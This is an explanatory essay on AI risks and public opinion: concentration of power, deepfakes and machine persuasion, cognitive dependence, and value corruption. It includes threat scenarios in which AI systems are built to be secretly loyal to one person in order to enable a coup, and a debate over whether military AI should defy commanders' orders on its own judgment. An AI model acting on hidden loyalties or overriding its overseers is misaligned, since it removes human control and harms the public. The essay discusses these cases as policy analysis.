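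Politicians on both sides fear that a few people will use AI to impose their will on the rest, but they suspect different people. Senator Sanders' office, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, accuses "AI oligarchs" such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos of investing in AI to expand their own wealth and power. President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI*, 2025). That order reflects a fear that left-leaning companies will build their politics into everyone's software.

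A question about a president using AI to crush the opposition would have the same problem. In December 2025, more than half of American voters already thought Trump was wielding too much power (Quinnipiac University, 2025). Many would take the question to be about him, and the answers might well reverse under a Democratic president.

A broad alliance against concentration of power is possible when the culprit is left unnamed. The seven letters compared earlier mostly left this risk out, but "Avoiding Concentration of Power" is one of five themes in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI safety. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed again, along with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the heads of a teachers' union and an evangelical association. The Philadelphia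 Inquirer (2026) notes that these allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. They can oppose the companies' power without sharing those fears.

In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69 percent of 1,004 likely voters wanted to prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits broadly, while 16 percent preferred the view that concentration is natural and policy shouldn't punish size. The sponsor wrote both statements, and the first combines two popular ideas. The Project Liberty Institute, which signed the declaration, said the declaration's mechanisms for keeping AI competitive still need more detail.

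A declaration against concentration of power can therefore win broad agreement, because people can each have a different powerful actor in mind. That agreement is harder to keep for a law, which has to specify whose power it limits.

### Whether leaders would block action

Pessimists argue that elites will never act on this risk because they would be giving up their own power. Forethought gives this argument some support, since it considers heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. These same people would have to adopt most of the rules against one.

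In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon responded to the company's refusal in a way that suggests officials do resist limits on their power. But Anthropic accepted a large loss to keep a limit in place. Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude also include a section on avoiding dangerous concentrations of power, which Barak calls thoughtful.

Leaders also have a selfish reason to accept limits, because any of them could end up on the losing side. Suppose one of five leaders will seize total power unless they all agree on rules, and each is equally likely to be the one who does. Without rules, each has a one-in-five chance of gaining everything and a four-in-five chance of losing what they have. On average, a leader does better with the rules unless total power is worth more to them than five times what they have now. Someone already rich and influential may well not value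 it that highly.

The calculation changes once one competitor pulls ahead. A competitor with a 60 percent chance of winning would prefer the rules only if total power were worth less than about 1.7 times their present position. Forethought makes the same basic argument, without these invented numbers, in urging leaders to agree on limits before anyone knows who will be able to break them.

Rivals can also check each other's power out of self-interest. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports a poll in which seven in ten Americans said that Big Tech companies and their chief executives have too much power. The Little Tech Association, whose founding members include the startup investor Y Combinator and the review site Yelp, commissioned the poll. Smaller companies like these have money and a reason to lobby for competition rules, but they have less reason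 to care about secret loyalties in military AI.

American politics also has older traditions to draw on. Conservatives have long wanted to limit the federal government and progressives to limit corporations, but neither tradition belongs to only one party. The country's first major antitrust law, passed in 1890, is named after a Republican senator, John Sherman. Trump's first administration brought a monopoly case against Google in 2020, and Biden's continued it. The Constitution divides power among the president, Congress, the courts and the states on the assumption that each will guard its share.

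The Delphi panel ranked power centralization high, so the worry isn't a fringe one among experts, but the ranking is little help in predicting what leaders will do.

The pessimists are therefore probably right about some remedies and wrong about others. Leaders are likely to fight a measure such as breaking up a company, which takes away power they already use. A ban on secretly loyal AI is hard to oppose in public because it takes away only a power that no leader can admit to wanting.

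### Restricting AI or spreading it

Barak describes a conflict between keeping powerful models from most people to prevent misuse and giving many people access to prevent concentrated power. He leans towards wide access, with narrow restrictions for specific, measurable risks.

He also imagines how a panic over misuse could end. A terrorist group uses AI in an attack that falls short of a catastrophe, and the American government responds by keeping all new models from the public, so only the AI companies and the security services have the best systems. China starts a secret programme, and each side fears the other until one thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first. This is a story rather than a forecast, but every government in it is responding to a real danger.

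Open-weight models are the most thorough form of distribution. They weaken market dominance, because a customer who can download a good model needn't pay the leading company's prices. They are less useful against a coup. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a person, while a citizen with a downloaded model could run very few. The leading company would also have newer, unreleased models. A would-be dictator could also download an open model and retrain it.

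At the other extreme, only governments would have access to the best models. This would keep the models from most criminals, and advocates of a single national project, like the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, hope it would also improve security. But it would remove the competitors who might notice something wrong. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the director of such a project gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and these systems make the army's future weapons secretly loyal to him. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

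Barak adds that national security is among the riskiest uses of AI. He argues that if a system is reliable enough for national security, its developer should be able to make it safe enough for the public by monitoring its use as well as having it refuse harmful requests. A North Korean officer might try to misuse a model that can only refuse him, but would hesitate if the attempt could expose his whole operation.

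But a system can work reliably for a few thousand vetted officials and still fail when millions of strangers try to trick it. Barak acknowledges that the two settings face different attacks, but thinks failures can more easily go unnoticed in closed ones. He also works for a company that sells access to its models, so his preference for wide access suits his employer.

There are options between these extremes. Forethought wants companies to share general reasoning and strategic abilities widely, but wants close government oversight of AI that designs weapons. If some abilities are too dangerous to publish, legislators, courts and auditors could still have access to them. This would let a parliamentary committee use the same AI as the president without making it available to terrorists.

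### Measures that might serve both aims

Transparency is the least divisive candidate for action. Without releasing its models, a company could disclose what they can do, what rules it trains them to follow and how it uses its computing power. Regulators would then learn about any dangerous biological abilities the models have, and everyone else could see whether one company was pulling ahead.

Strong security inside AI companies also helps with both risks, provided it applies to senior executives. Access controls and logs that stop criminals from stealing a model can also stop its owner from tampering with it unnoticed. Armies could also buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that hidden loyalties built into one company's AI wouldn't affect every weapon.

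In the Demand Progress poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans preferred minimum national safety standards to letting developers decide whether a model is safe to release. Such standards could include most of these measures. But the question was about new models before their release, and a company planning to seize power would have no reason to release its best model, so the standards would also have to cover models that companies use only internally.

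A rule that AI systems must obey the law sounds even simpler. It would forbid them to help with a terrorist attack or a coup. Forethought recommends the rule but points out several difficulties. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is. A leader can also do great damage legally, and secretly training a model to be loyal to one person may not be a crime. In a dictatorship, where the ruler writes the laws, AI that obeys them would only strengthen the ruler.

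People who agree on preventing coups also disagree about how far an AI system should go in enforcing the law. Forethought wants autonomous military systems to refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal. Barak doesn't want AI to have that much independence. A system inside a classified facility has no access to the news or to people outside, so it may lack the information to tell whether an order is part of a power grab. He also considers it undemocratic for companies to decide when their products should defy a government. He would rather give strong AI to the legislators, judges and journalists who watch the government. If their oversight fails, though, an AI system's refusal may be the last safeguard, and relying on it means trusting the system to disobey people only when it should.

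## Epistemic degradation

Epistemic degradation, in which AI weakens people's ability to find out what is true, could make every other AI risk harder to deal with. Judges, legislators and journalists can restrain a powerful group only if they can find out what it is doing and convince others that they are right. The term covers at least five harms, and people agree much more about some than others.

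| Form | Main victims | Do they notice? | Do the parties agree on a remedy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake images and voices of real people | The person depicted, and viewers who believe the fake | The person depicted usually does | Yes, on bans and labels |
| Political misinformation | Voters | Rarely, or they would not believe it | No |
| Machine persuasion | People who change their minds for bad reasons | Rarely | Unknown |
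| Dependence that weakens people's own thinking | The user | Slowly, because it feels like help | Unknown, though both parties worry |
| Loss of a shared picture of reality | Everyone, including people who never use AI | They see the disagreement but may blame the other side | No |

One event can involve several of these. In January 2024, robocalls in a synthetic version of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to "save their vote" for November. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, reports that the calls reached an estimated 25,000 people. The calls faked a real person's voice and misled voters about how elections work, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

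### Why deepfakes unite and misinformation divides

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. The best evidence on what Americans want done about deepfakes is a survey of 1,202 adults in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). Respondents received a briefing and the strongest arguments on both sides before giving their view. Eight in ten still wanted to ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements, and as many wanted labels on all deepfakes shared publicly. This support is less likely to weaken under counterarguments than the support found in most polls, because respondents had already heard the other side.

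The first two rows below come from that survey. The next two are from Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025), and the last two are from an April 2026 poll reported in Napolitan News Service's *Fake News Is Less of a Threat Than Government Deciding What Is* (2026).

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
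| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 78% | 83% | 5 points |
| Require labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | 81% | 83% | 2 points |
| Government should restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information | 58% | 43% | 15 points |
| Technology companies should do so | 73% | 47% | 26 points |
| Worried about people using free speech to spread disinformation | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
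| More worried about the government deciding what to allow than about disinformation | 72% | 52% | 20 points |

The small gaps between the parties on deepfakes could be due to chance. The gaps are also small in other surveys, including Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds*, in which 84 percent of Republicans and 90 percent of Democrats supported protection against the unauthorised use of a person's voice and likeness. Both parties also worry about disinformation, but they disagree about who should remove it.

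This is probably because a deepfake has a victim and contains a falsehood that someone can check. A candidate can usually prove whether they said certain words. Officials can enforce the rule without deciding which party is right, and politicians of every party can imagine being the next victim.

Most political misinformation is harder to judge. Whether a tax cut paid for itself, for example, depends on which years are counted and what would have happened without it. Removing false claims of this kind requires someone to rule on what is true, and there is no one both parties trust to do so. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between 2024 and 2026. Over that period, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in federal agencies' information about the government rose from 26 to 49 percent, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent, according to AP-NORC's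 *State of the Facts 2026* (2026).

Support for restrictions follows the same pattern. Pew has asked about government limits on false information four times since 2018, and Democrats' support was highest under Biden and lowest under Trump. In 2023, 70 percent of Democrats supported such limits.

Many people regard any such referee as a censor. *Declining support for policing online falsities buttresses an executive order*, an article from the American think tank AEI, calls the restrictions "paternalistic online intermeddling". In a May 2025 poll for FIRE, an American free-speech group, 47 percent of voters prioritized protecting political speech, even if some deceptive content slipped through, while 37 percent prioritized stopping the deception. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) also reports that 81 percent were concerned that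 officials would abuse rules on AI content in elections to suppress criticism. FIRE has an obvious interest in these results, but they are consistent with the other pollsters' findings.

This fear used to be mainly Republican. IGC (2026), a research institute at Florida State University, found that support for uncensored speech on the internet fell from 67 to 57 percent among Republicans between 2022 and 2025, and rose from 31 to 41 percent among Democrats. By April 2026, 89 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans told Napolitan News Service that they worried about government efforts to restrict speech. Opinion on the trade-off can also change quickly. Napolitan reported that in January, Republicans were more worried about disinformation than about government control, by 58 percent to 38. Three months later, a narrow majority of them were more worried about government control.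 A law against misinformation would have to survive such shifts in opinion, as well as changes of president.

The consensus on deepfakes has limits too. One advertisement in the 2026 midterm elections showed Democratic politicians in bronze armour, plotting inside a Trojan horse. Few viewers could have mistaken it for a real scene, so a ban that covered it would ban satire. It would be even harder to decide whether to ban a fake video of a politician reading aloud something he really wrote, since only the performance is fake. In FIRE's poll, 43 percent thought the law should treat AI in campaigns like older editing software.

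Party interest could also divide politicians on an issue that unites their voters. More than 90 percent of the spending on AI-made advertisements in the midterms benefited Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Before the vote, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that Democrats wanted to make disclosure compulsory if they controlled Congress. A rule that seems neutral to people answering a poll can seem like an attack to the party that uses these advertisements more.

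### Machine persuasion

A chatbot can change someone's mind without faking anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing how well AI systems and skilled people do this, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI system or human persuader, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

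| Persuader | Average shift, compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It didn't improve their results by more than chance could explain. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a person, depending on which group that person belonged to.

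The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It averaged 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

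False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Machine persuasion is therefore a danger to knowledge as well as a commercial nuisance, because a campaign that doesn't care about accuracy loses little persuasive power by using an inaccurate model.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new donation. Participants were also paid to read and reply for about 14 minutes, which few voters would do for a campaign. An older paper, *This House Debates AI*, found a much closer contest, with the model Llama 3.1 winning 51.2 percent of its debates against experienced humans.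 Its raters judged who had won, though, not whether their own opinions had changed.

A single conversation probably does little lasting harm, but people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects accumulate. If they do, the companies that build the models will also have influence, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

The victim is also hard to identify. Someone who changes their mind because of a good argument has gained something, so a rule against persuasion would need an official to separate informing from misleading, which would restart the dispute over censorship. Requiring AI-made messages to be labelled avoids this, because it is possible to check whether a speaker is a machine, much like checking whether a candidate said certain words. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages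 as AI-made did not make them less persuasive. Labelling, the remedy that unites people on deepfakes, would therefore tell voters that they are talking to a machine but might not protect them from its influence.

### Dependence

Cognitive dependence is reliance on AI that leaves people less able to reason, remember or check claims without it. For example, a student who stops working through arguments because AI does it for them may never learn how. Someone who has a chatbot translate a letter from a language they never learned is not dependent in this sense, because they have lost no ability. Dependence becomes apparent when the AI is unavailable, or when it is wrong and the user has to notice.

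Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025) suggesting that people put less effort into questioning how a problem is framed when they work with language models. They also cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote with a model that favoured one side of an issue. The participants' stated views then moved towards that side. So writing with a model can influence what people think, even if they only wanted help with the wording.

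Neither result shows a lasting loss of ability. People who try less hard when they have a tool might try as hard as before without it, just as most drivers who follow a navigation app can still read a map. To show dependence, researchers have to let some people use AI for a while, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it. Even if they found a loss in one skill, a gain in another might make up for it.

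People who use AI can feel better informed while becoming less able to find out whether they are. They may not notice this loss because they experience the benefit first. In AP-NORC's survey, 46 percent of adults expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand, and 22 percent expected the opposite. Only 20 percent thought it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate.

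In the October ABC poll, majorities in both parties saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. A remedy is harder to imagine. Schools can set exams without chatbots, but adults who let a chatbot think for them have chosen to, and few people would support a law against that.

Dependence on a few similar models could also lead millions of people to absorb the same error or the same way of framing a problem. These errors may be harder to correct than a newspaper's, which rivals can point out in public, because a chatbot gives its answers in private. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also describe an opposite danger. A chatbot that remembers its users and aims to please them could confirm what each one already believes, hardening their separate views. Both could happen at once, with people using the same phrases to defend increasingly different beliefs.

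### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Studies of real elections have found less damage than many people predicted. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) found that 5.9 percent of election-related images were deepfakes. Most were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones drew only 0.1 percent of all views on the social network X. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, notes that people used AI to fake events in the 2024 elections less than researchers had expected.

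The 2026 American midterms were a harder test because spending on AI-made advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the*. The advertisements attacked candidates including Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and James Talarico in Texas, who both won. Analysts told KPBS that many of the advertisements were too absurd to persuade anyone. Foreign operations apparently had trouble finding an audience, as three networks of accounts linked to China drew attention mostly from within their own circles.

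These results have weaknesses. A losing candidate's advertisements may still have gained some votes, and nobody has measured how the same races would have gone without them. The Canadian study could count only the fakes it detected, and it found that realistic fabrications were less common than other deepfakes but drew more engagement. Covert operations sometimes do reach people. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to write stories for seven imaginary reporters and tried to place almost 100 of the stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate publications printed some of them.

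The claim that deepfakes decide elections has little support. A more plausible fear is that they make people doubt everything, including genuine recordings, which guilty politicians can then dismiss as fake. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how much voters like a candidate. Counting votes or views would not measure this kind of harm.

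### Whether the problem prevents its own solution

If trust does erode, the damage could reach beyond elections. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that a society whose public consensus and law enforcement have been weakened by AI will be less able to deal with more advanced AI risks. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. People need shared facts to reach a consensus.
2. AI erodes shared facts.
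3. So the worse epistemic degradation gets, the harder it becomes to agree on doing anything about it.

People can agree on a rule while disagreeing about most of politics, provided they share the few facts the rule depends on. In *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts* (Shearer, 2025), 83 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans said that voters of the two parties disagree even about basic facts. Yet about eight in ten people in each party want the same rules on deepfakes. For some AI risks, the facts that matter are technical, such as whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, so a loss of trust in experts would do more damage there.

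The evidence for the second step is weak so far. Pew got nearly the same result in 2016, years before ChatGPT was released. That year, 81 percent said that most Trump and Clinton supporters could not agree on basic facts. Of those who saw such disagreement in 2025, 67 percent said a major reason was that people interpret the same information differently, which would happen even without fakes. In AP-NORC's surveys, the share who blamed political division mainly on people relying on different facts was 43 percent in both 2020 and 2026.

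One measure did get worse. The share who found it easy to know whether information about the coming election was true fell from 38 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2026. But the share who found it easy to learn how to register to vote also fell, from 71 to 63 percent, and AI fakes can hardly explain that. Midterm elections may get less coverage, which could explain both declines. All these surveys depend on people's own judgement, so they would miss people who don't know AI has fooled them.

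If the third step is right, action will become harder as the problem grows. Public concern, at least, is rising, and action would be harder if people were indifferent. The share of Americans who told AP-NORC that AI will hurt society more than help it rose from 44 percent in 2025 to 52 percent in 2026. Nearly half were more concerned than excited about how AI will affect the way they get information, and only 11 percent were more excited.

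People who fear disinformation can still disagree about who is spreading it. In the same survey, 73 percent of Democrats said that Republican campaign messages are rarely or never based on facts, and 66 percent of Republicans said this of Democratic messages. More fear of political misinformation could therefore make a joint remedy less likely, as the argument predicts. Deepfakes seem to be an exception, since support for a ban has stayed around 80 percent as they have spread. The argument is best read as a reason to pass the rules people already agree on before trust falls further.

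It also leaves out that AI can help people find the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite a 2026 study, again led by Costello, in which AI persuaded people to adopt such beliefs. The same persuasive ability can serve either purpose, so much depends on what the developer or user tells the model to do.

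Ordinary chatbots currently do fairly well against political falsehoods. In tests that Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026, popular chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories about elections. But most failed to recognise AI-made images, audio or video, including some they had made themselves. They were therefore more useful against political falsehoods, which laws can hardly address, than against AI-made media, where people agree on a law.

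However, few people would accept a chatbot as a neutral judge of facts. Only 9 percent of adults in AP-NORC's survey were extremely or very confident that information from AI is factual. The company that built a chatbot also controls it, which gives each party a reason to suspect bias.

Software can help groups agree without settling factual disputes. On the deliberation platforms that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend, people vote on short statements instead of arguing in open comments. The software groups participants by how they vote and highlights the statements that win support across the groups. This rewards people for writing statements their opponents can accept, and such a platform is harder to swamp with machine-written text than an open comment page. It still needs a way to check that each participant is a real person. The platform could show two hostile groups that they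 want the same rule on deepfakes, though it wouldn't settle whether a tax cut paid for itself.

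## Value corruption

If every AI system were honest and accurate, much of the worry about epistemic degradation would go away, but value corruption might remain. A person who knows all the relevant facts and uses an AI system that is trying to help can still come to care about things they would reject if they could judge the change well.

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, described how this could happen in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). His argument starts from two known weaknesses of machine learning. The first is distributional shift. A system trained to recognise animals in ordinary photographs may fail on photographs taken in fog, because its training data had none. The second is that someone who searches for the system's weak points can create an adversarial example, such as a picture of a panda with a tiny change, invisible to people, that makes the system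 call it a gibbon. Dai sees no reason why human values should be exempt from these problems. People learned what to care about in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range their judgements may be close to random.

An "aligned" AI, meaning one that does what its users want, could take people out of that range without anyone intending harm. It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It could invent pleasures that part of them can't resist, as some people already find with video games. If they ask it for moral arguments, it could produce some that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Even a sincere attempt to find out what someone most wants could go wrong, because a system that searches a huge number of options for the one its user rates highest will tend to find options the user overrates.

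Dai's second problem is that other people's AI systems could deliberately manipulate someone's values, and attack looks easier than defence. An attacker can check whether the target now wants what the attacker intended, so an attacking system can learn from its successes. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. People who are certain of their values can tell an AI to block every message that might change those values, but anyone who thinks their values may be wrong would lose the chance to learn by doing so.

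Dai accepts that an aligned AI could push people in a bad direction compared with a world without AI, but still in a good direction compared with a world that had only unaligned AI.

Few researchers have worked on the problem under this name. In April 2026, the *Human-AI Safety* page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, was still marked as a stub, and Dai had written four of the first seven posts listed there.

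### How it differs from similar harms

Deception works through false beliefs, so correcting those beliefs should usually restore the person's old preferences. This doesn't work when someone's values have shifted, because they have no false belief to correct.

Ordinary persuasion can also change values, but for reasons the person would still accept after thinking for a week and hearing a good counterargument. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the change they measured after a conversation with AI disappeared within months, so it was probably too shallow to count as corruption, though repeated conversations might have a different effect.

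Moral progress is harder to distinguish from value corruption, because it also replaces old values with new ones, often against the wishes of people who held the old ones.

The permanent fixing of values, which some writers call lock-in, is almost the reverse of value corruption. A government might use AI to make sure that nobody ever questions its morality again, and the values it made permanent could be good or bad. Corrupted values can still change back. But a society that tried to protect its values from corruption by forbidding any change would cause lock-in.

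### A town that takes advice for twenty years

Suppose a small town starts asking an AI system for advice. The system never lies, no company profits from what the town decides, and people get what they ask for. At the start, most residents think that grown children should look after their ageing parents in person, even when it is tiring and dull.

- In the first year, exhausted carers ask for help. The system designs an artificial companion that talks to old people and reminds them to take their medicine. The parents like it and the carers get some sleep.
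- By the sixth year, people visit their parents less, and some feel guilty. They ask whether they should. The system tells them, accurately, that their parents report being happier than before, and offers an argument that a duty to parents is really a duty to make them happy.
- By the twelfth year, young adults who grew up with companions of their own find other people demanding. They ask how to quarrel less, and the system finds ways for them to need each other less.
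- By the twentieth year, nearly everyone regards visiting a sick parent as a hobby, like fishing.

Every few years the council asks residents whether they approve of how the town has changed. Each time nine in ten say yes, including the generation that has just grown up, though the residents of the first year would have been horrified by what the town has become.

People in a second town start out believing that daughters, and never sons, must give up work to care for their parents. They take the same kind of advice at the same pace, and after twenty years nobody there believes this any more. The first residents would have been horrified too, but many people today would call the change moral growth.

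### Three tests for corruption

Under one possible test, prior endorsement, a change is corrupt if the people concerned would have rejected it beforehand. This works well in some everyday cases. If a man who gambles when drunk asks a friend to hold his wallet, the friend should go by what the man said when sober. But both towns fail the test equally. The abolition of slavery would also have failed it in any society whose citizens supported slavery.

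The test is too weak when applied to each change separately. Suppose residents accept any change that leaves 95 percent of what they care about intact, and the town makes one such change a year. Every change passes the test, but if nothing lost ever returns, only about 36 percent of the original values remain after twenty years (0.95^20). Nobody asked the residents to approve that total change.

Ideal reflection is closer to the definition of value corruption. On this test, a change is corrupt if people would reject it after thinking about it with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. The test can distinguish the two towns if people who reflected this way would reject the rule about daughters but keep the duty to visit. People could dispute whether they would keep the duty. Someone who thinks only happiness matters would say that the first town had also made progress.

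Reflection may also be less safe than it sounds. Dai describes moral and philosophical reflection as one of humanity's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter, cousin_it, disagreed, arguing that reflection can lead anywhere and that instinct is what stops it. A grand theory may imply that killing a class of people will bring a golden age, while people feel instinctively that killing so many is wrong.

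*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, discusses the argument that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that give us reason to doubt them. If people favour their own group because this helped their ancestors to reproduce, the strength of that instinct is poor evidence that it is right. Instinct and reasoning can check each other, but they can fail in the same direction, and a persuasive enough argument might mislead both.

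The remaining test is how the change came about. People should have accurate information, hear the best objections, be free to refuse, and be able to go back. Nobody should steer the outcome for private gain. The first town does poorly on some of these conditions because the same adviser answered everyone, children never chose their companions, and after twenty years hardly anyone knew what the old way of life had been like.

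The second town's process was no better, so the process test can't explain why its result seems good. A defender of the test could say the second town was lucky. But Dai's worry also applies to fair processes, since someone can freely accept an honest offer of something they can't resist. The reflection test is therefore the better account of what corruption is, but only the process test uses facts an inspector could check. People who disagree about caring for parents could still agree that no single adviser should be the whole town's only one.

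### Why agreement is hard to build

People whose values have changed are usually content and have no complaint to make, whereas a candidate shown in a deepfake can complain and prove the video false. Some evidence is consistent with this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. But users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so a company that trained its models to maximise ratings could make the problem worse while its customers became more satisfied.

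There is also no agreed baseline for measuring the damage. Television, cars and contraception changed what people cared about long before chatbots did. Few people would choose the values of 1900 as the standard, and current values aren't an obvious choice either. Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one, and that it isn't clear what to align it with instead. As AI spreads, it will also get harder to tell what people would have valued without it, because there will be few people left whom it hasn't influenced.

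Even people who worry about value corruption differ on which values are at risk, so they object to AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) for different reasons. In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI, the Vatican warned that children who get used to chatbots may come to treat human relationships as transactions. Conservatives often fear that companions will replace marriage and children. Progressives are more likely to object to companies making money from loneliness, or to obedient female characters that teach men to expect obedience from women. All of them can support limits on companions for children, and some members of both American parties already back rules on companion chatbots.

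This agreement might break down over a specific case. Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks a chatbot whether to leave their parents' church, and the chatbot helps them think it through until they decide to leave. A religious critic may see a child talked out of the faith, while a progressive critic may see a young person who finally got a fair hearing. If the chatbot had talked the teenager into staying, the critics might swap sides. Opposition to "corrupting people's values" is therefore a valence issue only as long as the values are left unspecified.

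A campaign could avoid some of this by focusing on children and on companies that profit from attachment. The resulting child and consumer protections would be worthwhile, but they wouldn't help the adults in the first town. Dai also argues that decision-makers tend to neglect problems they can't easily see, and a harm is very hard to see when its victims enjoy it.

### Whether there is time to solve it

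Dai and the philosopher William MacAskill disagree about how much a short delay in AI development would help with problems like this one. MacAskill helped to found effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) urges the movement to work on more of the problems that would come with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental task as well as an expert. Its list of neglected areas includes AI-driven persuasion, the character of AI systems, human coups and gradual disempowerment, but not value corruption by name.

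In a comment on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* on 11 October 2025, Dai wrote that at least one of the dangers that don't involve an AI takeover probably has no acceptable solution without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. Defending people against AI manipulation may require progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes its reasoning good. Judging by neighbouring fields, that could take decades. Dai also worried that recruiting people to work on these problems would make it harder to build agreement on a pause, because their jobs and status would come to depend on having promising solutions.

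MacAskill answered two days later that the aim should be to do as much good as possible, whether or not anyone fully solves the problems. He supports slowing the period in which AI rapidly improves AI, and expects the first delays to help most. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the length of that period, every doubling is worth the same. Stretching it from six months to a year would then do as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to achieve. He thinks the benefit is probably even more concentrated in short delays, partly because they keep people from being taken by surprise. He also wants developers to train AI systems to work on these problems sooner, and governments to be ready to listen to the results.

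Dai replied on 20 October that a good future may require success on several problems at once. As an illustration, Dai compared f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with f(x)^4. If x is the length of a pause in years, f(x) can represent the chance of solving one problem, and f(x)^4 the chance of solving four equally hard, independent ones.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
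| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

Each decade adds less than the one before to the chance of solving a single problem, but the second decade adds slightly more than the first to the chance of solving all four. Going from six months to a year raises the chance of solving all four by only about 1 percentage point, while going from ten years to twenty raises it by 27 points.

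These numbers are not forecasts, and much of the contrast with MacAskill comes from the formula's assumption that the chance of failing on a problem halves only once every ten years. Even with a single problem, the extra six months would add less than 2 points. The disagreement therefore depends at least as much on how quickly people can make progress on moral and philosophical problems as on how many of them there are, and there is little evidence about the rate of progress. Dai added that the original warning does not depend on the shape of the curve.

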